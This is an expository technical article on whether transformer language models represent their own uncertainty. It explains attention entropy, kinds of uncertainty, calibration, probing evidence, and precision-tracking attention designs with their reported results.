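# Whether transformers represent their own uncertainty, and what attention entropy shows

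## The question and the concepts it needs

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses an operation called attention to take a weighted average of information from the current and earlier positions in the text. The attention weights are never negative and always sum to one, so they have the form of a probability distribution. One might therefore treat them as a measure of belief, and infer that a model is less confident the more widely it spreads its attention. The questions here are whether that inference holds and, more broadly, whether a transformer represents its own uncertainty at all.

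Researchers do infer a model's confidence from how concentrated its attention is. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026) takes concentrated attention to reflect "stronger model confidence, not necessarily correctness", and an even spread to reflect the greatest uncertainty. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) applies the same reading to models that handle images, where a high score means that the model is "looking at the image in a focused and confident manner". The company Harrison.ai uses the idea in a radiology system. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) describe a model that drafts X-ray reports and labels its answers HIGH, MEDIUM or LOW confidence. One of the label's three ingredients is how widely attention spreads at the last token. They call the feature an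 early one and warn that certain tokens, known as attention sinks, draw attention regardless of their meaning and so inflate the score.

*DeCoDrift* (2026), a paper on image segmentation, disagrees, arguing that the spread of attention has "no universally correct direction" because attention can also focus sharply on the wrong object.

### One token's path through a transformer

Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", the model first looks up a vector for the last token, "is", which is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, and its value after each layer is the hidden state at that token's position.

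Each layer contains several attention heads. From the hidden state at "is", a head computes a query vector $q$. From the hidden state at every position $j$ up to and including the current one, it computes a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$, which is the content the head can take from that position. The attention weights and the head's average are

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{average} = \sum_{j=1}^{t} a_j v_j,$$

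where $t$ is the number of positions and $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. The function on the left, softmax, turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. It would do the same to random scores, so the sum alone is no evidence of belief. A head with a weight of 0.9 on "Australia" produces a vector that consists mostly of what it extracted there.

The attention heads are followed by a feed-forward layer, a small network that works on each position separately. The heads and the feed-forward layer each add their output to the hidden state, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in the standard design, this stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. So a later layer can respond to uncertainty that arose earlier only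 if a hidden state contains some trace of it.

Normalisation rescales the hidden state to a standard size before each component uses it, and once more after the last layer. The model then multiplies the result by a matrix to get one score for every token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns those scores into next-token probabilities. "Canberra" might get 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

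Softmax therefore produces two sorts of distribution, one over positions in the text and one over possible next tokens. Shannon entropy measures the spread of either:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

Entropy is zero when one item has all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when $n$ items share the weight equally. With natural logarithms, the weights 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.17, while four equal weights have an entropy of about 1.39. Attention entropy is the entropy of one head's attention weights at one position, and output entropy is the entropy of the next-token probabilities.

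Attention entropy and the entropy of the model's next-token prediction are easy to confuse because they use the same formula. But a head can spread its attention over many tokens when the next token is predictable, or focus on a single token when the prediction is uncertain. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two entropies over 97,995 tokens of model-written reasoning and found a correlation of −0.19. If spread-out attention meant the model was unsure, the correlation should be positive. The paper averages the attention of all heads in a layer before computing the entropy, so this result doesn't show how single heads behave.

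### What the uncertainty is about

The statement "the model is confident" is incomplete until we say what the model is confident about. There are at least four possibilities, and a model can easily be confident about one but not another.

Output entropy measures uncertainty about the next token. It is high whenever several tokens would do, often because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Bakman, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, note that a model can know an answer and still produce several equally correct phrasings of it. Liang and colleagues give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". Output entropy also does not measure whether the answer is true. In an illustration by Liang and colleagues, a small model's repeated answers to a mathematics question agreed with one another but were wrong, so their spread would not have warned a user of the error.

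Uncertainty can also be about which hypothesis explains the context. For example, a prompt may not make clear what task the user has in mind. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, write the next-token probabilities as an average over the possible tasks, each weighted by how probable the context makes it. This average can hide the weights. If a sequence starts "1, 2,", the rule might be counting (3, 4, 5) or adding the last two numbers (3, 5, 8). Someone who knows that it is one of these rules, but has no idea which, can still be sure that the next number is 3. The output entropy is then zero, even though uncertainty about the rule is as large as it can be. Output entropy can also be at its maximum when the rule is certain, as it is for the next flip of a coin known to be fair.

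The fourth candidate is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These are distinct from attention weights, which the model computes afresh for each text. Training produces one set of weights, but other sets might have fitted the data equally well. Imagine ten copies of a model, trained separately, that predict a coin flip. If every copy gives heads a probability of one half, they all predict that the flip is random. If five copies give heads a probability of one and the other five give it zero, the average is still one half, but the uncertainty is now about which copy is right. The standard measure of this second kind of uncertainty is the mutual information between the prediction and the weights, which is the amount by which knowing the right weights would, on average, reduce the entropy of the prediction. It is mostly impractical to compute for language models. *Tracing Uncertainty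 in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that no tractable estimator exists at their scale and uses an approximation based on variance instead.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Throughout the literature, epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, is distinguished from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness that more knowledge would not remove. The coin-flipping copies illustrate this distinction. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, repeat an example of a weather forecaster who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can put it at 20% while having too little data to trust the figure. The probability alone does not show which of these two states the forecaster is in.

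The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what one holds fixed. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a die roll, which is random to someone who only watches but determined for someone who could measure all the relevant physical quantities. With chatbots, the line can shift during a conversation. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a user who asks "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" without naming a country, though the answer depends on it. The uncertainty is irreducible if the chatbot has to answer at once, but reducible if it may ask which country the user means.

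Young (2026) concludes in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how the data are collected. Suppose a fair coin flip fixes a hidden bit. Questions of type A have answers that are fresh coin flips, unrelated to the bit, while questions of type B have the bit itself as their answer. A learner trained only on type A is then asked a type B question. A million more type A examples would leave it at fifty-fifty, but a single type B answer would reveal the bit, so the uncertainty is reducible only if "reducible" means reducible by some data or other. This uncertainty is wholly epistemic by the field's usual measure, mutual information with the hidden bit, but not by the field's usual definition, which is the part of uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. For a language model, the analogous case would be a fact absent from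 the kind of text it trained on. More such text would not help, but one document in the prompt that states the fact would.

Kirchhof and colleagues count seven schools of thought on what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean. In the example where five copies are certain of heads and five of tails, one school finds maximal epistemic uncertainty because the copies disagree, while another finds almost none because only two hypotheses remain. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments on image classifiers in which estimates of the two supposedly separate kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes much of the confusion to using two words for many concepts. The terms can still be useful, as Kirchhof and colleagues say, but a claim that an internal signal measures "epistemic uncertainty" means little unless it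 specifies the hypotheses and the data that could decide between them.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers ten questions, six correctly and four wrongly, and attaches a confidence to each answer. The correct answers get 99%, 98%, 97%, 96%, 95% and 94%, and the wrong ones get 93%, 92%, 91% and 90%. These confidences rank the answers perfectly, because every correct answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, but they are poor probabilities, because they average 94.5% when only 60% of the answers are right.

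This score has good discrimination but poor calibration. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the example, the right answer has the higher score in all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 1. If the model had instead given every answer a confidence of 60%, its average confidence would have matched its accuracy exactly, but the AUROC would have been 0.5, no better than chance.

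Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on the use. A good ranking is enough to send the four most doubtful answers to a human checker. Deciding whether a 5% risk of error is acceptable requires calibrated scores, so that about 5% of the answers assigned that risk are wrong. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking, because one can replace the scores with the error rates observed at those scores on other questions, without changing their order. This can't help a constant score, which gives every answer the same rank. Liang and colleagues found that of 146 papers that test uncertainty scores against correctness, 81 report only ranking measures. Much of the evidence on attention and hidden states therefore concerns which answers are more doubtful than others, not how doubtful each one is.

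### Three senses of carrying an estimate of uncertainty

Someone who says that a transformer "carries an estimate of its uncertainty" could mean that the architecture sets a variable aside for it. A Kalman filter, an algorithm for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, has such a variable. It stores a variance alongside its estimate of the position and uses that variance to calculate how far each new measurement should shift the estimate. The path of the token "is" included no such variable. Every component adds to the same vector, and no coordinate of that vector is reserved for recording how reliable the others are.

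A weaker claim is that one can decode the uncertainty from the activations, the numbers a network computes on its way to an output. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity from a frozen model's activations. They keep probes simple because, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains, the result can be trivial if the decoding function is not limited in some way.

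Output entropy can trivially be recovered from the last hidden state. The model computes its next-token probabilities from that state by normalisation, one matrix multiplication and a softmax, so anyone with the vector and the model's weights can repeat those steps and calculate the entropy exactly. Liang and colleagues state the general rule that anything one can calculate from the token probabilities can also be calculated from the hidden state that produced them. A successful probe for output entropy at the last layer is therefore not evidence of self-knowledge. Probes are more interesting when they succeed at much earlier layers or recover something the token probabilities leave out. The second is possible because the step from hidden state to probabilities loses information, including the vector's overall length, which the final normalisation discards.

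The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, so that changing it changes what the model does. Being able to decode the information does not establish this, because activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the objects' positions, but replacing the activations there no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at those positions flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result in a language model that judges whether statements are true or false, where many of the features a probe relies on have little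 effect on the model's verdict.

There is some evidence that models use their own uncertainty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) studied when Google's Gemma 3 27B declines to answer, and they conclude that internal confidence signals drive the decision. The activations just before the answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, so a signal can drive a model's behavior even if it only weakly predicts whether the answer is right.

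## What attention passes on, and designs that add a measure of reliability

An attention head averages value vectors, and an average does not show how far apart the averaged numbers were. Suppose a head puts a weight of one half on each of two film reviews, and that one coordinate of their value vectors records how favourable each review is. If the values are +3 and −3, the head's output in that coordinate is

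$$\tfrac12 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-3) = 0.$$

Two lukewarm reviews with values of 0 also give an average of 0. The variance, which measures spread around the average, is 9 for the conflicting reviews and 0 for the lukewarm ones, but the head does not output it. Nothing that depends on this head's output alone can distinguish the two cases.

The average also loses the number of tokens that agree. Yu and Ha (2026), in *What Softmax Throws Away*, state this formally. If every token in the context appears $r$ times instead of once, with the same score $s_j$ and the same value vector, then the top and bottom of the average both grow by a factor of $r$:

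$$\frac{r\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{r\sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

One favourable review and nine identical ones therefore produce the same output. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves a similar result for a whole transformer. If the model has no information about position and every token can attend to every other, the sequences "10" and "1100" get the same representation, because attention preserves only the ratio of zeros to ones. The proof does not cover most language models, which normally have position information and let tokens attend only to earlier ones, but each of their heads still computes an average.

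### How an ordinary transformer can recover the spread and the count

One head's output omits the disagreement between the two reviews, but the hidden states at the reviews' own positions still contain it, and the model can pass it on by another route. A head cannot square a number, because value vectors are a linear function of the normalised hidden state, but a feed-forward layer can approximate squaring as closely as needed. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) notes that such layers can approximate practically any function of the vector at one position if they are wide enough. An early feed-forward layer could therefore write $v^2$ into the hidden state next to $v$. A head in the next layer that averages the squares would then return 9 for the conflicting reviews and 0 for the lukewarm ones.

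The average of the squares is not yet the variance. Two reviews with values of +3 agree perfectly, and their squares also average 9. A later feed-forward layer has to subtract the square of the mean, $m$:

$$\sum_j a_j (v_j - m)^2 = \sum_j a_j v_j^2 - m^2.$$

This gives 9 for the conflicting reviews and 0 for both pairs that agree. One head can compute both averages because a value vector has many coordinates.

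To recover the count, a head must also attend to a token that is not evidence. Many models begin every text with a start token. Suppose a head gives this token the same score as each of $n$ evidence tokens, and gives all other tokens a negligible score. Each of the $n+1$ tokens then has a weight of $1/(n+1)$. If one coordinate of the value vector is 1 at the evidence tokens and 0 at the start token, the head's output in that coordinate is $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.5 for one evidence token and 0.9 for nine. A feed-forward layer can convert this number back into $n$.

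The idea comes from Weiss and colleagues, who designed a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Their program in this language reads the attention weight on the start token, takes its inverse and subtracts one. They also trained ordinary transformers to report how often each letter in a sequence occurs. With a start token, a model with one layer and one head reached 100% accuracy, and its attention pattern closely resembled the one in the program. Without a start token, accuracy averaged 99.9% with two heads and 91.9% with one.

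Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, found the same solution in one-layer models that count tokens in sequences of ten, drawn from an alphabet of 32. Their best model with only two hidden units in its feed-forward layer was 99.9% accurate. The weight on the start token took a different value for each count, and the predicted count changed when the researchers varied only that weight, so the model was using it to count. Softmax models without a start token came close to full accuracy only when the token vectors and the feed-forward layer were both larger than the alphabet. The researchers explain that any feature shared by all tokens has a total weight of one whatever the input, so it cannot serve as a counter.

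The method becomes less accurate as the count grows. Going from nine tokens to ten raises the output from 0.900 to 0.909, but going from 99 to 100 raises it only from 0.9900 to 0.9901, a difference that rounding in the model's arithmetic can easily hide. The number of tokens that agree is also an imperfect measure of evidence, because nine newspapers that reprint one agency report would count as nine sources.

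A head can also weight tokens by reliability. The standard measure of reliability is precision, the inverse of variance, so a measurement with variance 4 has precision 1/4. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, adding $\log \lambda_j$ to the score of a token with precision $\lambda_j$ multiplies its weight by $\lambda_j$ before normalisation. An ordinary head can do this if one coordinate of the key holds the token's log-precision and the matching coordinate of the query is constant. Given two equally relevant measurements, 10 with precision 1 and 20 with precision 1/4, the head assigns them weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and returns 12, the standard statistical estimate when the errors are independent.

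Combining this with the start token gives more. Let the start token have a score of 0 and a value of 0, and let each piece of evidence have the score $\log \lambda_j$. Then

$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j v_j}{1+\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad \text{weight on the start token} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

These are textbook formulas in Bayesian statistics. They apply when an unknown number has mean 0 and variance 1 before any measurement (the prior) and the measurements have independent, normally distributed errors. The output is then the mean of the posterior (the probabilities after the evidence), and the weight on the start token is the posterior's variance. For the measurements 10 and 20, the head returns 6.7, pulled towards zero by the prior, and the start token's weight is 0.44. A second coordinate of the value vector can copy that weight into the hidden state.

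A standard transformer has no variable set aside for uncertainty, but one unmodified head can compute an estimate and its variance if the keys already contain the right precisions. To test whether training leads models to such solutions, researchers compare small transformers with an exact posterior.

### The Bayesian Filtering Transformer

Some researchers have built a measure of reliability into the transformer instead of leaving it to training. *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise* (Long, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bayesian Filtering Transformer that stores a precision for every coordinate of every hidden state. The team works at LinkedIn, where recommendation models must handle new items with little data.

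They interpret a transformer layer as one cycle of a Kalman filter, a tracking algorithm that maintains a variance along with its estimate. In their reading, attention is the observation step, and the value vectors of other tokens are noisy measurements of the state at the current position. The residual addition combines the observation with the current estimate, and the feed-forward layer predicts the next state.

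For the observation, they multiply each attention weight by the average precision $\bar\lambda_j$ at position $j$ and rescale the results to sum to one. This is equivalent to adding $\log \bar\lambda_j$ to the attention score. The new weights $\tilde a_j$ give the average $e = \sum_j \tilde a_j v_j$.

A standard layer then adds $e$ to the hidden state $h$ in full. Long and colleagues first multiply it by a gain $K$, which depends on the precision of the hidden state, $\lambda$, and the precision of the observation, $\lambda^{\text{obs}}$:

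$$K = \frac{\lambda^{\text{obs}}}{\lambda + \lambda^{\text{obs}}}, \qquad h' = h + K e, \qquad \lambda' = \lambda + \lambda^{\text{obs}}.$$

When attention is much less reliable than the current hidden state, the gain $K$ is close to 0 and the layer changes the hidden state little. On this account, the standard transformer has a gain fixed at 1.

The analogy with a Kalman filter is loose. A Kalman filter multiplies the gain by the difference between the measurement and the current estimate, then adds the result to the estimate. With an estimate of 10, a measurement of 12 and equal precisions, the gain is 1/2 and the filter arrives at 11, whereas $h + Ke$ gives 16. The formula makes sense only if the attention output $e$ represents a correction, but Long and colleagues describe it as an estimate of the state. They also present the standard transformer as the special case in which every precision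 equals 1. Their formula gives a gain of 1/2 in that case, but a standard transformer adds the attention output in full, which corresponds to a gain of 1. That gain would require an infinitely precise observation or a hidden state with a precision of zero.

A standard model can weaken what attention passes on even though its gain is fixed. When a head puts most of its weight on a start token whose value is zero, its output shrinks, much as it would with a small gain.

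What the design adds most clearly is an estimate of how reliable each attention output is, based on how much the value vectors disagree:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda^{\text{obs}}} = \frac{\sum_j \tilde a_j (v_j - e)^2 + 1/d}{n_{\text{eff}} + 1}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j \tilde a_j^2}.$$

Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of tokens that the head averages. It is 1 if one token has all the weight and $n$ if $n$ tokens share it equally. The terms $1/d$ and $+1$ act as one imaginary extra observation, which keeps the variance above zero. With $d = 32$, the variance is 3.01 for the two conflicting reviews and 0.01 for the two lukewarm ones. The attention output is 0 in both cases, so the hidden state does not change. But if the hidden state's precision was 1 before, it is now 1.33 after the conflicting reviews and 97 after the lukewarm ones, so later layers can respond to the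 difference.

The estimator assumes that the value vectors are independent, noisy measurements of the same quantity. That assumption is plausible for repeated ratings but often wrong for language. In "The capital of Australia is", a head that attends to both "capital" and "Australia" combines two different facts, and the formula would count the difference between them as noise.

After the feed-forward layer, the precision in each coordinate becomes

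$$\lambda'' = \left(\frac{(1+J)^2}{\lambda'} + Q\right)^{-1},$$

where $J$ is the rate at which the layer's output in that coordinate changes with its input there. If the layer doubles a number, its variance quadruples. $Q$ is extra noise that the model learns. Without it, precision would grow with every layer until the gain fell to zero and attention lost its influence. The rule treats each coordinate separately and ignores errors that several coordinates share.

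A small network computes each token's starting precision from its embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. In the recommendation experiments, Long and colleagues also give the model each item's frequency in the data, and rare items start with a lower precision.

### What the added precision improved

In those experiments, a model ranks every item in a catalogue by how likely a user is to choose it next. Long and colleagues modified three existing models and tested them on film ratings from MovieLens and on five categories of Amazon purchases, with 20 runs of each. The table shows the relative change in how often the user's actual next choice was among the model's top ten.

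| Dataset | SASRec | BERT4Rec | HSTU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | +3.8% | +3.5% | +2.8% |
| Sports | +5.1% | +7.8% | +7.6% |
| Instruments | +3.7% | +7.1% | +15.1% |
| Games | +2.0% | −0.4% (not significant) | +5.5% |
| Toys | +1.6% | +3.8% | +3.2% |
| Beauty | +1.0% (not significant) | +2.8% | +4.8% |

The absolute changes are small because the task is hard. SASRec's hit rate on Sports rose from 4.96% to 5.22%, and the largest gain, HSTU's on Instruments, was an increase from 9.48% to 10.91%. HSTU normally has no feed-forward layer, so Long and colleagues also compared their version with an HSTU that had only that layer added. Precision tracking still improved the hit rate on five of the six datasets, by 3.3% to 19.1%, and made no significant difference on MovieLens.

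The gains were concentrated on rare items. For SASRec on Sports, the hit rate rose by 14.5% for the rarest fifth of items and by 0.4% for the most popular fifth. This would be expected if the model had learned to account for its uncertainty about rare items.

The precisions inside the trained model do not fit this explanation well. In the second layer, the variable computed as a precision was higher for rare items than for popular ones, about 16 against 10, although the model had seen less data on the rare items. Their gain was lower, about 0.77 against 0.85. The correlations with an item's frequency were weak, at −0.08 for precision and 0.13 for gain. Long and colleagues attribute this to attention delivering noisier observations for rare items, so that the model relies on its feed-forward layers instead. But noisier observations add less precision, and rare items start with less of it by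 design, so their higher precision must come from the feed-forward rule or from the learned part of the starting values.

Long and colleagues conclude that precision tracking works largely as a regulariser, a constraint during training that helps a model do well on new data, and that the benefit arises in the feed-forward step. The unmodified models had no information about item frequency, so some of the improvement on rare items could come from that information rather than from precision tracking.

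In a second set of experiments, without such a hint, Long and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from SQuAD, whose answers are short passages in a given text. They replaced between 0% and 40% of the words in the training answers with wrong ones and tested the models on clean questions. The score, F1, measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. Focal loss, the second baseline, gives less weight in training to words that the model already predicts confidently.

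| Corrupted answer words | Precision tracking | Standard fine-tuning | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.359 | 0.331 | 0.309 |
| 10% | 0.288 | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| 20% | 0.300 | 0.293 | 0.299 |
| 30% | 0.291 | 0.280 | 0.293 |
| 40% | 0.299 | 0.284 | 0.293 |
| All runs | 0.307 | 0.296 | 0.297 |

Over all 100 pairs of runs, precision tracking improved on standard fine-tuning by 3.9%. The largest gain, 8.3%, was on clean data, which had no wrong labels to give less weight to. Among the corrupted sets, the gain grew with the share of wrong words, from −0.7% to 5.1%.

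In another test, the model had to answer questions from one relevant passage mixed with 4 to 19 irrelevant ones. Its average score rose from 0.137 to 0.148. The gain was again largest with the fewest irrelevant passages (10.3%) and was 4.5% with the most, but it was not statistically significant in any single setting. Long and colleagues expect precision tracking to help most where the signal is weakest. Their rare-item results fit this expectation, but their language-model results mostly do not.

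All these experiments measure whether the model's answers improve. None tests whether the precisions are correct, meaning that hidden states with a precision of 4 have errors with a variance of 1/4.

### Robust Filter Attention and Kalman Linear Attention

Racioppo (2026), in *Robust Filter Attention*, derives a different form of attention from a model of how a hidden quantity moves over time. Each token is a noisy measurement of that quantity. To estimate its current value, a head carries every earlier measurement forward to the present and takes a weighted average. The further a measurement has to travel, the more random disturbance it may have missed. The variance at distance $\Delta$ is

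$$\sigma^2(\Delta) = \alpha e^{-2\mu\Delta} + \beta,$$

where each head learns $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the rate of decay $\mu$. If $\alpha$ is negative, tokens become less reliable with distance. If it is positive, they become more reliable, because the error in the original measurement fades as the head carries it forward.

This precision depends only on distance, so a rumour and an official record that are equally far back have the same precision. A token's content affects its weight through a second factor, which lowers the weight if the token's measurement lies far from the current query. Racioppo lets this weight fall off more gradually than it would if errors were normally distributed.

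The derivation relies on the strong assumptions that the dynamics are linear and that, within a head, the noise and decay are the same in every direction. Racioppo also treats the measurements as independent, although they share some random disturbances. The method therefore overstates the amount of evidence, increasingly so in longer texts. Like a standard head, it adds only the estimate to the residual stream, so later layers do not receive the precision.

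Racioppo trained six-layer language models on 512-token stretches of Wikipedia articles and tested them on longer ones. The baselines used two common ways of representing position. RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens. Racioppo compared the models by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that actually follow.

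| Model | 512 tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 27.93 | 40.55 | 100.63 | 202.36 |
| ALiBi | 28.59 | 27.30 | 26.54 | 26.30 |
| Robust Filter Attention, light damping | 27.54 | 26.73 | 29.46 | 37.19 |
| The same without the distance-based precision | 27.69 | 28.71 | 38.11 | 62.83 |
| Robust Filter Attention, strong damping | 27.91 | 26.68 | 26.37 | 28.16 |

The precision makes almost no difference at the training length, but removing it raises perplexity at 4,096 tokens from 37 to 63. ALiBi still does best at that length, with a simple distance penalty and no explicit estimate of uncertainty. Racioppo attributes this to the overcounting, because the filter's penalty levels off with distance and distant tokens keep adding up, while ALiBi's penalty keeps growing. Much of the benefit over RoPE may therefore come from giving distant tokens less weight, which doesn't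 require tracking precision.

Shaj, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Linear Attention*, replace attention altogether. Their layer reads the text from left to right and maintains a running belief of fixed size, made up of a mean and a precision for each coordinate. It does not go back to earlier tokens. The precision changes at each token by the rule

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{t-1}}{\bar a^2 + \bar p\,\lambda_{t-1}} + k_t^2 \Lambda_t.$$

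The first term is what remains of the earlier precision. $\bar a$ sets how fast old information decays, and $\bar p$ is the random drift between tokens, called process noise. If $\bar p$ is 0.1, the first term can never exceed 10, so precision cannot keep growing just because the text is long. The second term is the precision the new token adds. The layer computes both $k_t$ and $\Lambda_t$ from its input.

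The observed value $v_t$ does not appear in this rule. If the layer assigns the same reliability to every review, a +3 followed by a −3 leaves it with the same precision as two zeros, so the conflict does not make it less certain. Any Kalman filter behaves this way when the noise level is taken as known, and so does the start-token construction, whose variance depends only on the precisions. In the Bayesian Filtering Transformer, conflict between sources lowers the precision because the design estimates the noise from their disagreement. Kalman Linear Attention can reflect conflict only indirectly, if earlier layers have learned to assign a low $\Lambda_t$ to tokens that contradict what came before.

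Shaj and colleagues assume linear dynamics that stay the same throughout the text, normally distributed noise and independent coordinates. They trained models with 180 million parameters on 10.9 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy on eight tests of language and common-sense reasoning. A standard transformer scored 42.2%, a model made of the new layers scored 42.8%, and a hybrid, which replaces only the transformer's last attention layer, scored 45.0%. With 45 million parameters, the transformer scored 34.8% and the hybrid 38.3%, but nearly nine tenths of that difference comes from one yes-or-no test on which the transformer scored below chance. At the larger size, the same test accounts for a little under two fifths of the hybrid's gain over the transformer.

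An experiment on small artificial tasks isolates the role of precision better. When Shaj and colleagues set the process noise to zero, the balance between old and new information no longer depended on how much evidence the layer had accumulated. Accuracy fell by 14.9 percentage points on copying only the relevant tokens from a sequence and by 12.1 points on compressing a sequence into one vector, but hardly changed on memorisation and exact recall. So precision affects the model's behaviour in this design. Shaj and colleagues do not claim that the precision is calibrated, and their language models pass only the mean from one layer to the next.

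### Missing information or unused information

If a model improves after researchers give it a precision variable, that doesn't prove the original model had no information about reliability. It may have had the information and used it poorly, or the new design may have improved training for some other reason, as regularisation would. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to look inside the unmodified model to see whether the information was already there.

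Long and colleagues did something close to this with an existing one-billion-parameter language model, in which a learned gate scales each head's output up or down. They applied their variance formula to the model's attention weights and value vectors without further training. As the context grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the effective number of tokens per average rose from 32.5 to 70.7 in the deeper layers, and the calculated precision rose by 28%. The gate value rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. They conclude that the information was present in the model's attention but the gate could not access it.

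That claim is a little too strong. The researchers calculated the precision using every attention weight, but the gate receives only the hidden state, and they did not check whether the hidden state also contained the precision. An unchanged gate could also be the right response, since averaging more tokens does not make the result more reliable if the tokens are largely redundant. The researchers did not test whether replacing the gate with their calculated gain would improve the model's predictions, and they leave that for future work.

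Yu and Ha's evidence is more direct because they trained probes on both the original and the modified models. They change the denominator of softmax so that repeating evidence changes the output. Standard attention divides by the sum of the exponentiated scores $m_j$, but they divide by $(\sum_j m_j^p)^{1/p}$, with $p$ slightly above 1. Repeating the evidence $r$ times then makes the output vector $r^{1-1/p}$ times as long. With $p = 1.1$, nine copies give an output 22% longer than one copy does.

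In models that predict the next connection in a changing network, such as which user will edit which page, the change helped a little. Simple probes explained 41.8% of the variation in a set of network statistics, up from 40.0%, but this average gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The AUROC of the models' own predictions rose from 0.860 to 0.863, with improvements in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

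The result was different for a system that answers questions from several retrieved passages. Yu and Ha tested whether a probe could detect that some of the necessary passages were missing. It barely could with standard attention (AUROC 0.585), but did better with the modified attention (0.790). The part of the system meant to give complete evidence a higher score did not improve (AUROC 0.614 before and 0.609 after). Here the original model did lack the information, at least in a form that a simple probe could read, but supplying it did not make the system use it.

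In a model of events in space and time, the added signal was present immediately after attention but did not reach the output, because the next step erased it by normalising the vector to a standard length. When Yu and Ha moved the normalisation to before attention, where most current language models have it, the signal survived.

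## What attention entropy measures

Researchers who look for uncertainty inside an unmodified transformer often start with attention entropy, the entropy $H$ of one head's attention weights at one position. Measured in bits, $H$ lies between 0 and $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. The number $2^H$ is easier to interpret because it acts as an effective number of attended tokens. Equal weights on four tokens give 2 bits and an effective number of 4, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.24 bits and an effective number of 1.18.

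Many papers divide the entropy by $\log n$, which gives a number between 0 and 1. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) does this for models that process images, and Li and colleagues do it for text, because the maximum raw entropy grows with the number of visible tokens. But a head that divides its attention equally between four tokens then has a normalised entropy of 1 if the text has only those four tokens, and 0.17 if it has 4,096. Normalising also reversed one of Li and colleagues' findings. With raw entropy, the tokens with the most diffuse attention drew on more distant text than those with the sharpest, but with normalised entropy, the tokens with the sharpest attention drew on slightly more distant text.

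*Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) uses another variant, the 2-Rényi entropy, which replaces Shannon's formula with $-\log \sum_j a_j^2$. The corresponding effective number, $1/\sum_j a_j^2$, appears in the Bayesian Filtering Transformer's variance formula. None of these measures depends on which tokens get the weight. If a head moves a weight of 0.97 from "Australia" to "The", and the other tokens share the remaining weight equally before and after, its entropy stays the same.

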